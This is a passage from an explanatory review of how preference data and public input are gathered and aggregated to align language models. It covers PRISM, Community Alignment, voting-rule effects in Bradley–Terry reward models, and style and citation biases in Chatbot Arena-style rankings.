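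About half the ideas in the resulting public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. Both models used the same human labels for helpfulness, so the written principles supplemented preference labels rather than replacing them.

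The two models scored 72.3% and 72.4% on a general knowledge test, and human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. Their ratings on harm differed by 22 Elo points, equivalent to one model winning about 53% of comparisons, but the paper calls the score "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it's unclear which model did better. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes. It was also more willing to answer some contentious factual questions. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the model with Anthropic's constitution refused to answer.

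None of these tests directly measured whether the models followed their principles. The public constitution would also help little with the meal-delivery plan. It favours the response that is "as truthful as possible", but also the friendliest one and the one most likely to promote good mental health. Huang and colleagues didn't ask participants how to rank these aims and left the trade-offs to the model. They suggest using examples of model behaviour next time to show participants what an abstract principle would mean in practice.

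### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. They didn't read OpenAI's Model Spec. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where opinions differ, ranked four possible answers to each by their own preference, and gave reasons.

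Anthropic's participants said what they wanted from a model in general (stated preferences), while OpenAI's ranked actual answers (contextual preferences). OpenAI's approach is close to what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend, because it used unguided rankings as evidence for revising a written standard.

To find where the public disagreed with the Spec, OpenAI had a version of GPT-5 rank the same answers according to the Spec. The model agreed with participants about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility and fairness, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The Spec can't be credited with all of the agreement, because OpenAI had already trained the model on human preference data. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would show how much the Spec contributed.

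Researchers and a reasoning model then turned the disagreements into proposed changes. The researchers noticed some points that the automated method missed, such as participants' wish for an assistant to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI adopted some proposals for the next version of the Spec and set aside or postponed others. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company updated its guidelines on political content but didn't act on participants' support for politically tailored content or erotica.

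OpenAI says its internal review considered dangers that the rankings couldn't reveal, including large-scale political persuasion aimed at individuals. Someone ranking four answers has no reason to think about what would happen if a campaign generated a million of them. This applies the argument about third parties, and it is a reasonable ground for overruling a survey. But OpenAI, which sells the product, decided when the argument applied, and it didn't consult the people it had surveyed about the final wording.

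## The case for asking identified people and keeping their disagreements

Researchers who take a pluralist view of preference data agree with Arena's founders that people should judge answers by their own standards, but they object to collecting judgments from whoever happens to take part and averaging them. An average doesn't show whether the 27 in 100 judges who passed over the flattering reply to the meal-delivery plan have something in common, such as having lost money on a business. Pluralists would choose participants deliberately, store a description of each person with their ratings, and keep the disagreements in the data.

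Some proponents of this approach hope to build assistants that adapt to each user. Others want a single default that a mixed population could accept, or a model whose answers vary as public opinion does. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that all of these plans depend on data from which a model can learn how people differ.

### How pooling can pick the wrong winner

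Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a person's judgment but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the person is. They imagine a company whose assistant helps students apply to college. The company asks customers whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Most customers are well off and prefer other content, so the assistant learns to leave the grant out.

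Suppose that reading about the grant makes each of 80 well-off students one point worse off and each of 20 poorer students 20 points better off. Mentioning the grant then benefits the students by 3.2 points on average, but they would vote 80 to 20 against it.

Majority rule would make the same mistake. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning doesn't follow majority rule either. It ranks answers by their Borda count, which is equivalent to a well-known voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average share of the votes across all the answers it could face:

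$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers and $p(a,b)$ is the share of people who choose $a$ over $b$. An answer compared with itself counts as getting half the votes.

The proof depends on how training fits the scores. The Bradley–Terry model fits the votes best when each answer's predicted total wins equal its actual total. Only these totals have to match, so an answer with more wins overall gets a higher score, even if it loses to its closest rival in direct comparisons.

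The numbers in another of their proofs could describe three answers to a student who asks how to pay for college. The answers are a guide to applying for financial aid, some budgeting tips and a stock reply. The table's middle columns show how much each answer benefits each of three groups of students.

| Answer | 60 students | 30 students | 10 students | Average benefit | Votes against the other two answers | Borda count |
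|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid guide | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 60 + 60 = 120 | 0.57 |
| Budgeting tips | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 40 + 90 = 130 | 0.60 |
| Stock reply | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 40 + 10 = 50 | 0.33 |

The aid guide has more than twice the average benefit of the budgeting tips and beats both other answers by 60 votes to 40. But the tips come first when the votes are pooled, because they beat the stock reply by 90 to 10. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these votes gives scores of about 1.03 for the guide, 1.17 for the tips and 0 for the stock reply. These scores predict that the tips will beat the guide 54% of the time, but they actually lose to it 60% of the time.

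Without the stock reply, the guide would have won. So whoever picks the answers people compare can change the winner without changing anyone's opinion. Voters can also gain by misreporting what they think. For example, if the 60 students who benefit from the guide all voted for the stock reply over the tips, the guide would come first.

The theorem assumes unlimited votes, every pair of answers compared equally often, and a reward model free to give each answer any score. Real training data are much patchier. Arena's ranking may come closer to these conditions because Chiang and colleagues weighted the votes so that frequent pairings of models wouldn't dominate. So a model could, in principle, rank above one that beats it head to head.

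Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if the differences between people are random noise of the same kind for every answer. Pooling can mislead when a group of people consistently gains or loses more from some answers than other people do, as with the Pell Grant.

Collecting more votes of the same kind wouldn't solve this problem. If an answer splits voters evenly against a neutral alternative, its supporters might each gain three points while its opponents each lose one, or its supporters might each gain one while its opponents each lose three. On average the answer helps people in the first case and harms them in the second, but the votes are identical. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know how strongly people feel, or at least who they are.

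### How PRISM recorded the person with the rating

As far as Kirk and colleagues know, PRISM was the first dataset to link people's ratings of models' answers with their detailed survey responses. They recruited its 1,500 participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and collected the data between November 22 and December 22, 2023. In the United States and Britain, they tried to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere, they ran 33 national studies so that no single region would dominate. Participants earned £9 an hour, and the task took about 70 minutes on average.

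Participants first filled in a survey about their background and their experience with language models, in which they could describe their ethnicity and religion in their own words. They also briefly described their values. Then they imagined instructing an AI model and wrote down how it should always behave. Kirk and colleagues call these instructions a "constitution". Common themes were factual accuracy, professionalism, a human manner and avoiding harm.

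In the second stage, each participant had six conversations with language models. They could raise any subject in two of them. For another two they chose something important to them or representative of their values, and for the last two, something that people in their community or country would disagree about. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the position as a number from 1 to 100 but never displayed it, so that participants wouldn't anchor later ratings on earlier ones.

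The conversation continued with the model whose answer had scored highest, and the participant rated two alternative answers from that model at each later turn. Afterwards they rated the model on qualities such as factual accuracy and fluency, marked how much each quality had mattered to their choice, and described what an ideal conversation would have been like. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models and 68,371 rated answers.

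A slider can capture the strength of a preference. Someone who rates two answers 95 and 5 makes the same choice as someone who rates them 55 and 50, but cares much more about it. Researchers can always turn ratings into choices, but not the reverse. But people use sliders differently. A generous rater's 70 may mean the same as a strict rater's 50, so adding up ratings across people is risky.

Limiting the models' answers to 50 words spared participants fatigue and made the answers easier to compare, but it also made them unlike most of what assistants now write. In 50 words, a model could tell the meal-delivery entrepreneur that the forecast leaves out cancellations, but it could hardly redo the calculation. PRISM is therefore better evidence about how people want a model to handle a sensitive subject than about how much detail or help they want.

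### What changes with the people who are asked

Kirk and colleagues used the data for three case studies. In the first, they tested whether different people talk to models about different things. They used software to group the opening prompts by meaning, which put 70% of them into 22 topics and left the rest unsorted. They then estimated how each topic's share varied with gender, age, birth region, ethnicity and religion, allowing for the type of conversation. Of these estimates, 11% were significant at the 99% level, while chance alone would produce about 1%. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did. Older participants talked more about elections and travel, and people born in the United States asked about abortion more than those from any other region.

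Most topics still attracted a mix of people. When Kirk and colleagues looked at small groups of very similar prompts, 84% of the groups were at least as demographically mixed as a random draw. In one group, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. Even people who asked the same thing had different preferences, so differences in topic can't explain all of the disagreement.

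In the second case study, Kirk and colleagues ranked the models using a method inspired by PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. The method simulates someone moving from model to model, with each step more likely to lead to a model that wins more comparisons. A model's score is the share of time spent there. The ranking changed depending on which people and conversations were included. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects but not in unguided conversations, and Anthropic's Claude 2 did the reverse. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, while Mistral-7b rose seven places in Africa.

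Some of these shifts may be due to chance. Even random groups of 100 participants produced noisy rankings, with collective preference spread fairly evenly among the top ten models, and each regional group was only part of the sample. There is stronger evidence for the contrast with Chatbot Arena. When the researchers applied the same method to Arena's data, OpenAI's GPT models did significantly better than in PRISM, and open models such as Zephyr-7b did significantly worse. The people in the two datasets differed, but so did the prompts, since Arena's visitors asked more about coding and other practical tasks. PRISM's participants also gave lower scores when a model refused to engage, but refusals, length and formatting together explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

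The third case study is the most relevant to the pluralist argument. Kirk and colleagues drew groups of participants at random, let each group pick the model it rated highest, and checked how much other people liked that model. They varied group size from 10 to 100 people, and also tried groups of only men, only white people, or only people aged 45 and over. They measured how much people liked a model by its average rating and by how often participants rated it highest in the opening turn.

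Small groups were more likely than large ones to pick a model that people liked less. In the American sample, groups of men made worse choices for the population than groups drawn from everyone. Groups of 100 white participants appeared to make slightly better choices for the whole population than representative groups of the same size, but worse choices for participants who weren't white, a loss that an average for the whole population would not show.

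No model won a majority of first choices. Participants in the American sample chose the most popular model 45% of the time when it was among the answers on offer. Choosing at random among four answers would give 25%, so participants agreed to some extent. Kirk and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't expect a single model to satisfy everyone. But participants who preferred another model may have liked the most popular one almost as much, and first choices alone don't measure how much they would gain from a model of their own.

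### What people say they want and what they choose

PRISM can also be used to compare the same people's stated and contextual preferences. In the survey, participants used a slider to show how far they agreed that it is important for a model to be factual, fluent, creative and so on. The same qualities came up again after each conversation, when participants explained their choice of model.

How much participants said in the survey that a quality mattered to them was only weakly correlated with how much they said, after a conversation, that it had influenced their choice of answer. For example, someone who said factual accuracy mattered a great deal wasn't much more likely than others to give it as a reason for choosing a particular answer. The influence participants reported was strongly correlated with how well they thought the model had done on that quality, except for safety.

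This may have explanations other than people being inconsistent. Almost everyone rated factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness as important, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. Answers that barely differ between people can't predict much about how those people will differ later. A quality may also be irrelevant to the conversation, as safety usually is when someone wants a recipe. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may be responsible.

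People differed far more over whether a model should reflect their values. The average score was 54, with a standard deviation of 26, so some participants wanted this very much and others hardly at all. A developer who wants to serve everyone therefore faces disagreement over whether a model should adapt to people's values at all.

The weak correlation is a problem for developers who ask the public for principles, as Anthropic did with its public constitution. People can vote for truthfulness in general and still prefer an answer that leaves out an unwelcome truth. It is equally a problem for developers who rely on votes and thumbs ratings, because a person's choice in one conversation may be a poor guide to what they would say they want. Kirk and colleagues recorded both kinds of preference but didn't establish which developers should follow when the two conflict.

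### How researchers have used PRISM since

PRISM's rankings are now of historical interest, because newer models have long since replaced the 2023 models it covers. The link between each person and their ratings has proved more useful, mainly for work on personalization. *PEARL* (2026) describes PRISM as the only public dataset in which identified people both rate several models' answers to the same prompt on a numerical scale and fill in a preference survey.

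*PEARL* reports, as evidence of substantial disagreement, that participants' average ratings had a standard deviation of 11.5 points and that even the model people agreed on most had a spread of more than 13 points between people. These figures probably overstate the disagreement, because participants wrote their own prompts and so weren't judging the same answers, and because some people simply give higher ratings than others.

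*P-GenRM* (2026) uses PRISM to test reward models meant to predict one person's preferences. The test set converts the ratings into choices between pairs of answers and drops pairs whose ratings differ by less than 10%. This keeps each person's identity but loses most of what the slider recorded about the strength of their preferences. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) separates what a whole population likes from what makes an individual different. It builds on a method that describes each person's tastes as a different mix of a few shared components, so a model can learn someone's tastes from a small number of ratings. *PRISM-X* (2026) trained models on the earlier data, then invited some of the original participants to take part again.

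Personal data don't help if the reward model doesn't use them. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained 25 reward models on overlapping parts of PRISM and compared how well they predicted choices they had and hadn't been trained on. Their performance depended most on which language model had written each answer. The reward models learned to favour the style of the generally popular models. When a participant preferred an answer from an unpopular model, they often predicted the choice incorrectly unless they had trained on it. Pluralists want to preserve these exceptions, but ordinary training led the reward models to memorize them.

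### Giving people answers they can disagree about

Knowing who the judges are also doesn't help if all the answers they see are very similar. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, give the example of someone telling a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some users would welcome a reply about the comfort of their faith, while others would prefer a secular reply about how healing takes time. A model may only ever offer the secular one.

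To find out how common this is, they surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for help talking to one's mother, and chose among four short answers. One was a model's default answer. The researchers selected the other three so that two expressed opposing values and one was balanced.

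Most of the answers varied along one of two dimensions that political scientists use to compare cultures. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasize autonomy and diversity. Zhang and colleagues placed each participant on both dimensions based on the answers they chose. They then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had another model, GPT-4o, place their answers on both.

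In every country, participants were spread widely across both dimensions. When writing in English, the 21 models clustered almost entirely in the corner for secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of participants' positions fell within the range the models covered. The models were less one-sided in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

The 41% figure may exaggerate the gap. Zhang and colleagues excluded every case in which someone chose the default answer when they calculated participants' positions. Those answers leaned the same way as other models' answers, so including them would probably have moved participants closer to the models. But the wide spread among the remaining choices shows that many people will take a more traditional answer when offered one.

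For these everyday prompts, a participant's country accounted for little of the variation. A developer who trained one model for Italy and another for India would therefore miss most of the disagreement within each country.

The usual way to get several answers to a prompt is to ask a model repeatedly and rely on the randomness in how it picks words. Zhang and colleagues found that this produces different wording but mostly the same values. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers included one with traditional values, and 30% included one with survival values. When they instead asked a model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", the shares rose to 60% and 53%, even though the request named no particular values.

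The researchers used PRISM's opening prompts to test whether this matters for training. GPT-4o played a person with, for example, consistently traditional values, and picked the answer in each set that best suited those values. The researchers trained Llama models on these choices and measured how often the trained model's answers were more traditional than the original model's, where 50% would mean no change. With one common training method and a small Llama model, the figure was 49% when the answers came from repeated requests to a single model, 56% with PRISM's own answers from 21 models, and 81% with the deliberately varied answers. Because an AI judge supplied the preferences, the experiment provides no evidence about what people want. But it shows that someone with clear and consistent values could fill in a survey like PRISM and have little influence on the model.

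This led to Community Alignment, a dataset that uses the varied answers from the start. Its participants are separate from the 15,000 people in the survey.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| When collected | Late 2023 | Spring and autumn 2025 |
| Participants | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 3,603, in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
| Comparisons in languages other than English | 1% | 66% |
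| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| Answers to the opening prompt | Up to four, from different models | Three deliberately varied and one default, all from one model |
| What participants record | A rating for each answer | The best of four answers, with a written reason in 44% of cases |
| People judging the same prompt | One | At least ten for 2,582 prompts |

The last row matters most for measuring disagreement. When ten people choose among the same four answers, their choices can differ because the people differ or by chance, but not because they asked different questions. Researchers can also see whether a 60–40 split is related to a recorded characteristic such as age. However, participants often judge answers to questions they didn't ask, so they lack the private knowledge of a question's purpose that makes Arena votes attractive. Community Alignment partly makes up for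 this by letting participants write all the follow-up questions and some of the opening ones.

### Who takes part for money

A survey participant earns the same whichever answer they choose, while a user who asks for a letter to their landlord wants to send it. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that paid participants' incentives may not match those of the wider population. Zhang and colleagues offered between $28 and $90 an hour through a data-labeling company, depending on country and education. They tested participants' attention, sometimes by offering only one answer that was relevant to the question. Participants also had to explain many of their choices, and auditors graded the explanations. More than 350 people were removed after failing several checks.

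These checks catch careless work, but they may also affect which answers participants choose. Zhang and colleagues told participants to rely only on their own opinion and to ignore what "the company or others might value". But somebody who has to justify a choice to an auditor may pick the answer that is easier to defend. For example, a participant who found one answer kinder might choose the one with more facts.

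Neither sample represents the world. PRISM includes only English speakers, and Kirk and colleagues say it still leans white, Western and educated. Community Alignment has conversations in five languages, but its instructions were in English, and participants had to explain their choices in English so that auditors could read the explanations. Even the Hindi and Portuguese data therefore exclude people who speak no English. About 77% of the American participants had finished a college degree or other education after high school, and only 8% had gone no further than high school. In India, 69% of participants were men. Many people over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call.

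Zhang and colleagues recruited a second wave to correct some of these imbalances, and released a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. They couldn't balance it by education. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward models did much worse on choices by people with no more than a high-school education, unless those choices were in the training data. They found no difference in these people's English or choice of topics. Less educated people may have different preferences, which would be a good reason to recruit more of them. But nearly all of them came from the second wave, so the way they were recruited may explain the result instead.

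Asking participants about themselves also makes it harder to recruit many of them. Arena has millions of votes partly because it doesn't ask visitors for personal information. PRISM took more than an hour of each person's time and asked for sensitive details such as religion, which Kirk and colleagues recognize as a privacy risk even without names.

### How much of the disagreement comes from the design

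Two-thirds of PRISM's conversations were supposed to be about values or controversy. Participants given the controversy prompt did talk much more about abortion, gender and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, while unguided conversations tended towards recipes, travel and popular culture. This makes PRISM useful for studying disagreement, but the amount of disagreement in it can't be taken as typical, because people who ask for something like a spreadsheet formula probably all want much the same answer.

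Community Alignment has the opposite bias in its questions and a similar one in its answers. The researchers told the model that wrote the shared opening prompts to avoid politics, health, hate speech and several other sensitive areas. But they deliberately made the answers differ in values. For example, people can split over religion when choosing between replies about grief only if one of the replies is religious. Such a split shows that people differ, but not how often users would encounter the difference or how much they would mind.

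Unguided conversations in PRISM come closest to ordinary use, and researchers can analyze them separately. But the answers were at most 50 words long, and the participants had just finished a survey about their values. To estimate how much disagreement matters in practice, a developer would have to combine this kind of data with records of what users ask.

### Choosing a rule for the disagreements

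Even with perfect data about who disagrees with whom, a developer would still have to decide how to use it. In the college example, standard preference learning selects the budgeting tips. Copeland's voting rule, which counts how many rivals each answer beats by a majority, would select the aid guide. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a developer could apply either rule to the same set of pairwise votes. The developer has to choose between them on other grounds, and today usually does so without noticing, by using the standard formula.

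Ranking answers by average benefit isn't neutral either. It would help the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving extra weight to intense preferences could be dangerous when a small group holds extreme ones. Averaging also requires a way to compare one person's benefit with another's, which neither choices nor sliders provide.

They propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that labelers disagreed or applied different standards. They tested it on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, where some labelers had judged helpfulness and others had judged harm. To keep the prompt from revealing which standard applied, they had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite standard. They then compared scores for pairs of answers to prompts designed to get around an assistant's safety training. An ordinary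 reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of cases. Scoring each answer by the low end of its predicted range reduced this to 13%, with only slightly lower accuracy in predicting which answers people found helpful.

The method needs no information about individual people, but it works only as well as its cautious rule, which judges every answer by its harshest likely critics. That rule makes sense when the question is how to cut down a stop sign. For the business plan, it could exclude both frank criticism and warm praise, because some people dislike each, and leave a bland reply that nobody much wants.

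Personalization seems to avoid the choice by giving each person what they prefer, so the 73 would get flattery and the 27 would hear about the cancellations. Kirk and colleagues doubt that every preference should be satisfied. They mention participants who want models to seem human, despite evidence that this can cause harm, and preferences that conflict with other people's interests. They also note that people who discuss a question together may reach a different view than they would alone, so separate ratings can't show what compromise a group would accept.

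The participants have no say in which of these rules a developer applies. Kirk and colleagues designed PRISM partly to give more people an active role in shaping AI, but they describe that role as thin, because people who provide feedback rarely share in the profits from it. The PRISM data are public, and any developer can use, reweight or ignore them.

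## Is style part of what people want or a distortion of their votes?

A vote applies to the whole answer, including its length and layout. Two models could warn the meal-delivery entrepreneur about cancellations equally well, one in a plain paragraph and the other under a bold heading with a list of next steps. If most people vote for the second, they may have found it easier to use, or it may just have looked more thorough. A developer who learns from their votes would want to copy the layout only if it made the answer easier to use.

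The votes don't record whether style was part of what people wanted or distorted their judgment, so researchers have tried to work this out statistically. They mainly use style control, which estimates models' scores while holding length and formatting constant.

### Adding style to the Bradley–Terry model

Chatbot Arena introduced style control in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a post by the research group that then ran the site, explains the method. Style control adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula for each measured difference between the answers themselves:

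$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

Here $z_1$ to $z_4$ measure the differences between the two answers in length and in numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The regression fits the coefficients $\gamma_1$ to $\gamma_4$ together with the scores, and uses the same coefficients for every pair of models. If longer answers win more often than the models' scores alone would predict, $\gamma_1$ is positive, and models that usually write long answers lose part of their score.

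LMSYS normalizes all four features in the same way. If $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the two answers' values for a feature, then

$$z = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}\right)$$

Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative to the answers' combined length. If one answer has 520 tokens (words or parts of words) and the other has 500, the ratio is about 0.02. For answers of 40 and 20 tokens, the gap is also 20 tokens, but the ratio is 0.33. The outer step rescales these ratios so that one unit equals one standard deviation, a typical difference between two paired answers.

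Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so when the regression omits length, the coefficient for lists includes some of length's effect. The coefficient for length could likewise include the effect of something that nobody measured.

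The table shows how the overall ranking changed for five models, all now obsolete.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Five models had shared sixth place, so a modest change in score could move one of them far up or down the ranking. LMSYS began the post by asking why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low when people's experience suggested otherwise. The adjusted ranking fits that experience better, but that is weak support for the method, since a wrong adjustment could also produce the ranking people expected.

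### What length and tone are worth

In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and tone to the list of features in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the tone of each model's replies into five levels, from very negative to very positive. Length still had the largest coefficient, 0.2381, compared with 0.0290 for headers, the highest of any formatting feature. A very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.0285 and a negative one −0.0428, while emoji made almost no difference. When the ranking was adjusted for these features, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

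To see what 0.2381 means, suppose two equally strong models comment on the business plan, one in 600 tokens and the other in 300. The relative difference is 300 divided by 900, or 0.33. Turning this into a probability takes an assumption about how much relative length usually varies between paired answers. If the standard deviation is also 0.33, the longer answer has an advantage of exactly one unit, and its chance of winning is

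$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.2381}} \approx 0.56$$

With a standard deviation of 0.2, the chance would be 60%, and with 0.5 it would be 54%. A one-unit advantage in headers would raise the chance only from 50% to 50.7%.

Six extra votes in 100 can make a large difference to a model's ranking if it always writes the longer answer. One unit of length is worth about 41 points on the Elo scale, nearly as much as the 44 points between first and 28th place in Arena's November 2026 ranking.

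Tone looks more important in the raw votes. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But these win rates don't adjust for which models wrote the answers, and models that write more positive answers may also be better in other ways. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Chen and colleagues think is because some users asked a model to insult them for fun.

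The classifier's instructions also show how hard it is to separate tone from content. The classifier is supposed to ignore how positive or negative the subject is, but its instructions describe a negative tone as "slightly dismissive, mildly critical". An answer that points out the missing cancellations could easily get that label. Sentiment control would then partly compensate a model for votes it lost by criticizing the plan. A developer who values candour might welcome that, but it goes beyond adjusting for style.

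### Citations that don't support the claim

Citations are the clearest example of how an answer can appear to have substance it lacks. A heading can help readers navigate even a poor answer, but a citation can't help them verify a claim if the cited page is about something else.

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, studied how voters respond to citations. For seven weeks in spring 2025, they ran a separate tab on Chatbot Arena where two anonymous models searched the web before answering. They collected 12,652 votes on 13 models. When they added the number of citations to the Bradley–Terry model, it had a coefficient of 0.209, so answers with more citations tended to win more often. (Length had a coefficient of 0.334, but less than half that when users just wanted to look up a fact.)

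The researchers then checked whether the citations supported the claims attached to them. They took roughly 100 conversations from each of eight categories, such as recommendations and factual lookups, and downloaded more than 20,000 web documents. A language model split each answer into claims paired with their citations and judged whether each page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. Human experts checked some of the results. The researchers then added the numbers of supporting, contradicting and irrelevant citations to the regression.

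Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273. If one unit is again a standard deviation, a one-unit advantage in either type raises the win rate in an otherwise even match from 50% to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Voters apparently rewarded irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones.

Miroyan and colleagues call the analysis purely correlational, and longer answers tend to have more citations of every type. Readers might also have found some of the "irrelevant" pages useful, because the pages covered a related subject or the model had inferred slightly more than they said.

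Experiments that vary the citations address some of these problems. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some of them random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to check. In a larger randomized experiment with a sample representative of the American population, links and citations increased trust even when they were wrong or invented (*Human Trust in AI Search*, 2025). Both experiments measured trust rather than votes, but they make it harder to attribute the pattern in Search Arena to answer length or to better models citing more.

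Not everyone rewards extra citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 12,249 comparisons in which 102 researchers judged answers to scientific questions. Both models in a comparison worked from the same retrieved documents, and the researchers could open the sources. With length and content held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations reduced an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points. Citing a more varied set of sources raised it by 1.8 points. In a smaller dataset of 169 comparisons, annotators with PhDs penalized answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list.

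These judges were experts in research, which may explain why the number of citations alone didn't impress them. They were also interested in checking the answers, so the comparison can't show whether expertise or that interest matters. Still, the preference for citations in Search Arena seems to depend on who is judging and how, which supports treating it as a shortcut that voters take when they can't or don't verify an answer.

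### When the correction removes something useful

Headings and extra length can make an answer more useful. Someone relighting a boiler may need numbered steps, and a reply that redoes a business plan's forecast has to be longer than one that says the forecast is wrong. If voters chose these answers because they were more useful, style control wrongly lowers the scores of the models that wrote them.

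In the raw comparisons from Scale AI's SEAL Showdown, an answer that was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These figures don't account for which models wrote the long answers, so Scale AI fitted a regression with controls for length, formatting and loading time. With these controls, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth, mainly because of its long answers, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat took the lead. Scale AI's choice of controls decided which developer came first, and the company sells training and evaluation data to AI developers.

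The control for loading time is the most questionable. Some models are slow because they reason before they answer, so a preference for slow answers may not be pure distortion, even though nobody wants to wait. When Scale AI controlled for loading time alone, the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from second place to seventh, while the ordinary version fell from second to fourth. If reasoning improved the answers, the control removed part of that improvement from the ranking.

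Controlling for formatting is easier to defend in at least one case. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text through the interface that Scale AI used, so users saw answers without headings or bold. Adjusting for this moved o3 from ninth place to fifth. Users could learn little about the quality of o3's reasoning from the missing formatting, which a single instruction might have fixed.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, give the most detailed recent analysis of these problems. They used 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, and measured only the text voters could see when they voted. Besides length and formatting, they measured sentence length, readability and variety of vocabulary (the average share of distinct words in each 50-word stretch).

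In a regression of Compar:IA votes on formatting features alone, an increase of one standard deviation in bold text went with 19% higher odds of winning. With all the features included, the figure was 11%, enough to turn an even match into a win rate of 52.6%. A more varied vocabulary went with 16.8% higher odds, and greater length with 8.3%. Bold text mattered more than length in Compar:IA, whereas LMSYS found the reverse. The two groups standardized their features differently and had different voters and models, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Because longer answers also tend to have more bold text and lists, each feature's estimated effect depends heavily on which others are in the regression.

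With a score for every model in the regression, a good model that always writes long answers can't by itself create an association between length and winning. But the same model may write more when it has more to say, and the scores don't account for that. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question where a step-by-step explanation makes the answer both longer and better. In that case, the regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the better explanation.

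Some patterns in Compar:IA fit the idea that voters reward usefulness. Extra length was associated with 45% higher odds of winning among short answers but only 6% higher odds among long ones, as one would expect if short answers often left something out. Bold text did well in advice and summaries, but not in translations, where it has no obvious purpose. The evidence from translations is weak, though, because there were few of them and the researchers identified tasks with untested keyword rules.

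Other patterns look more like first impressions. In the full regression, bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after one exchange, but only 3.1% higher odds when they voted after several. The association for varied vocabulary, which people can notice only by reading, hardly changed. Perhaps people care less about how answers look after spending longer with two models. But voters decide whether to continue, so those who do may differ from the start.

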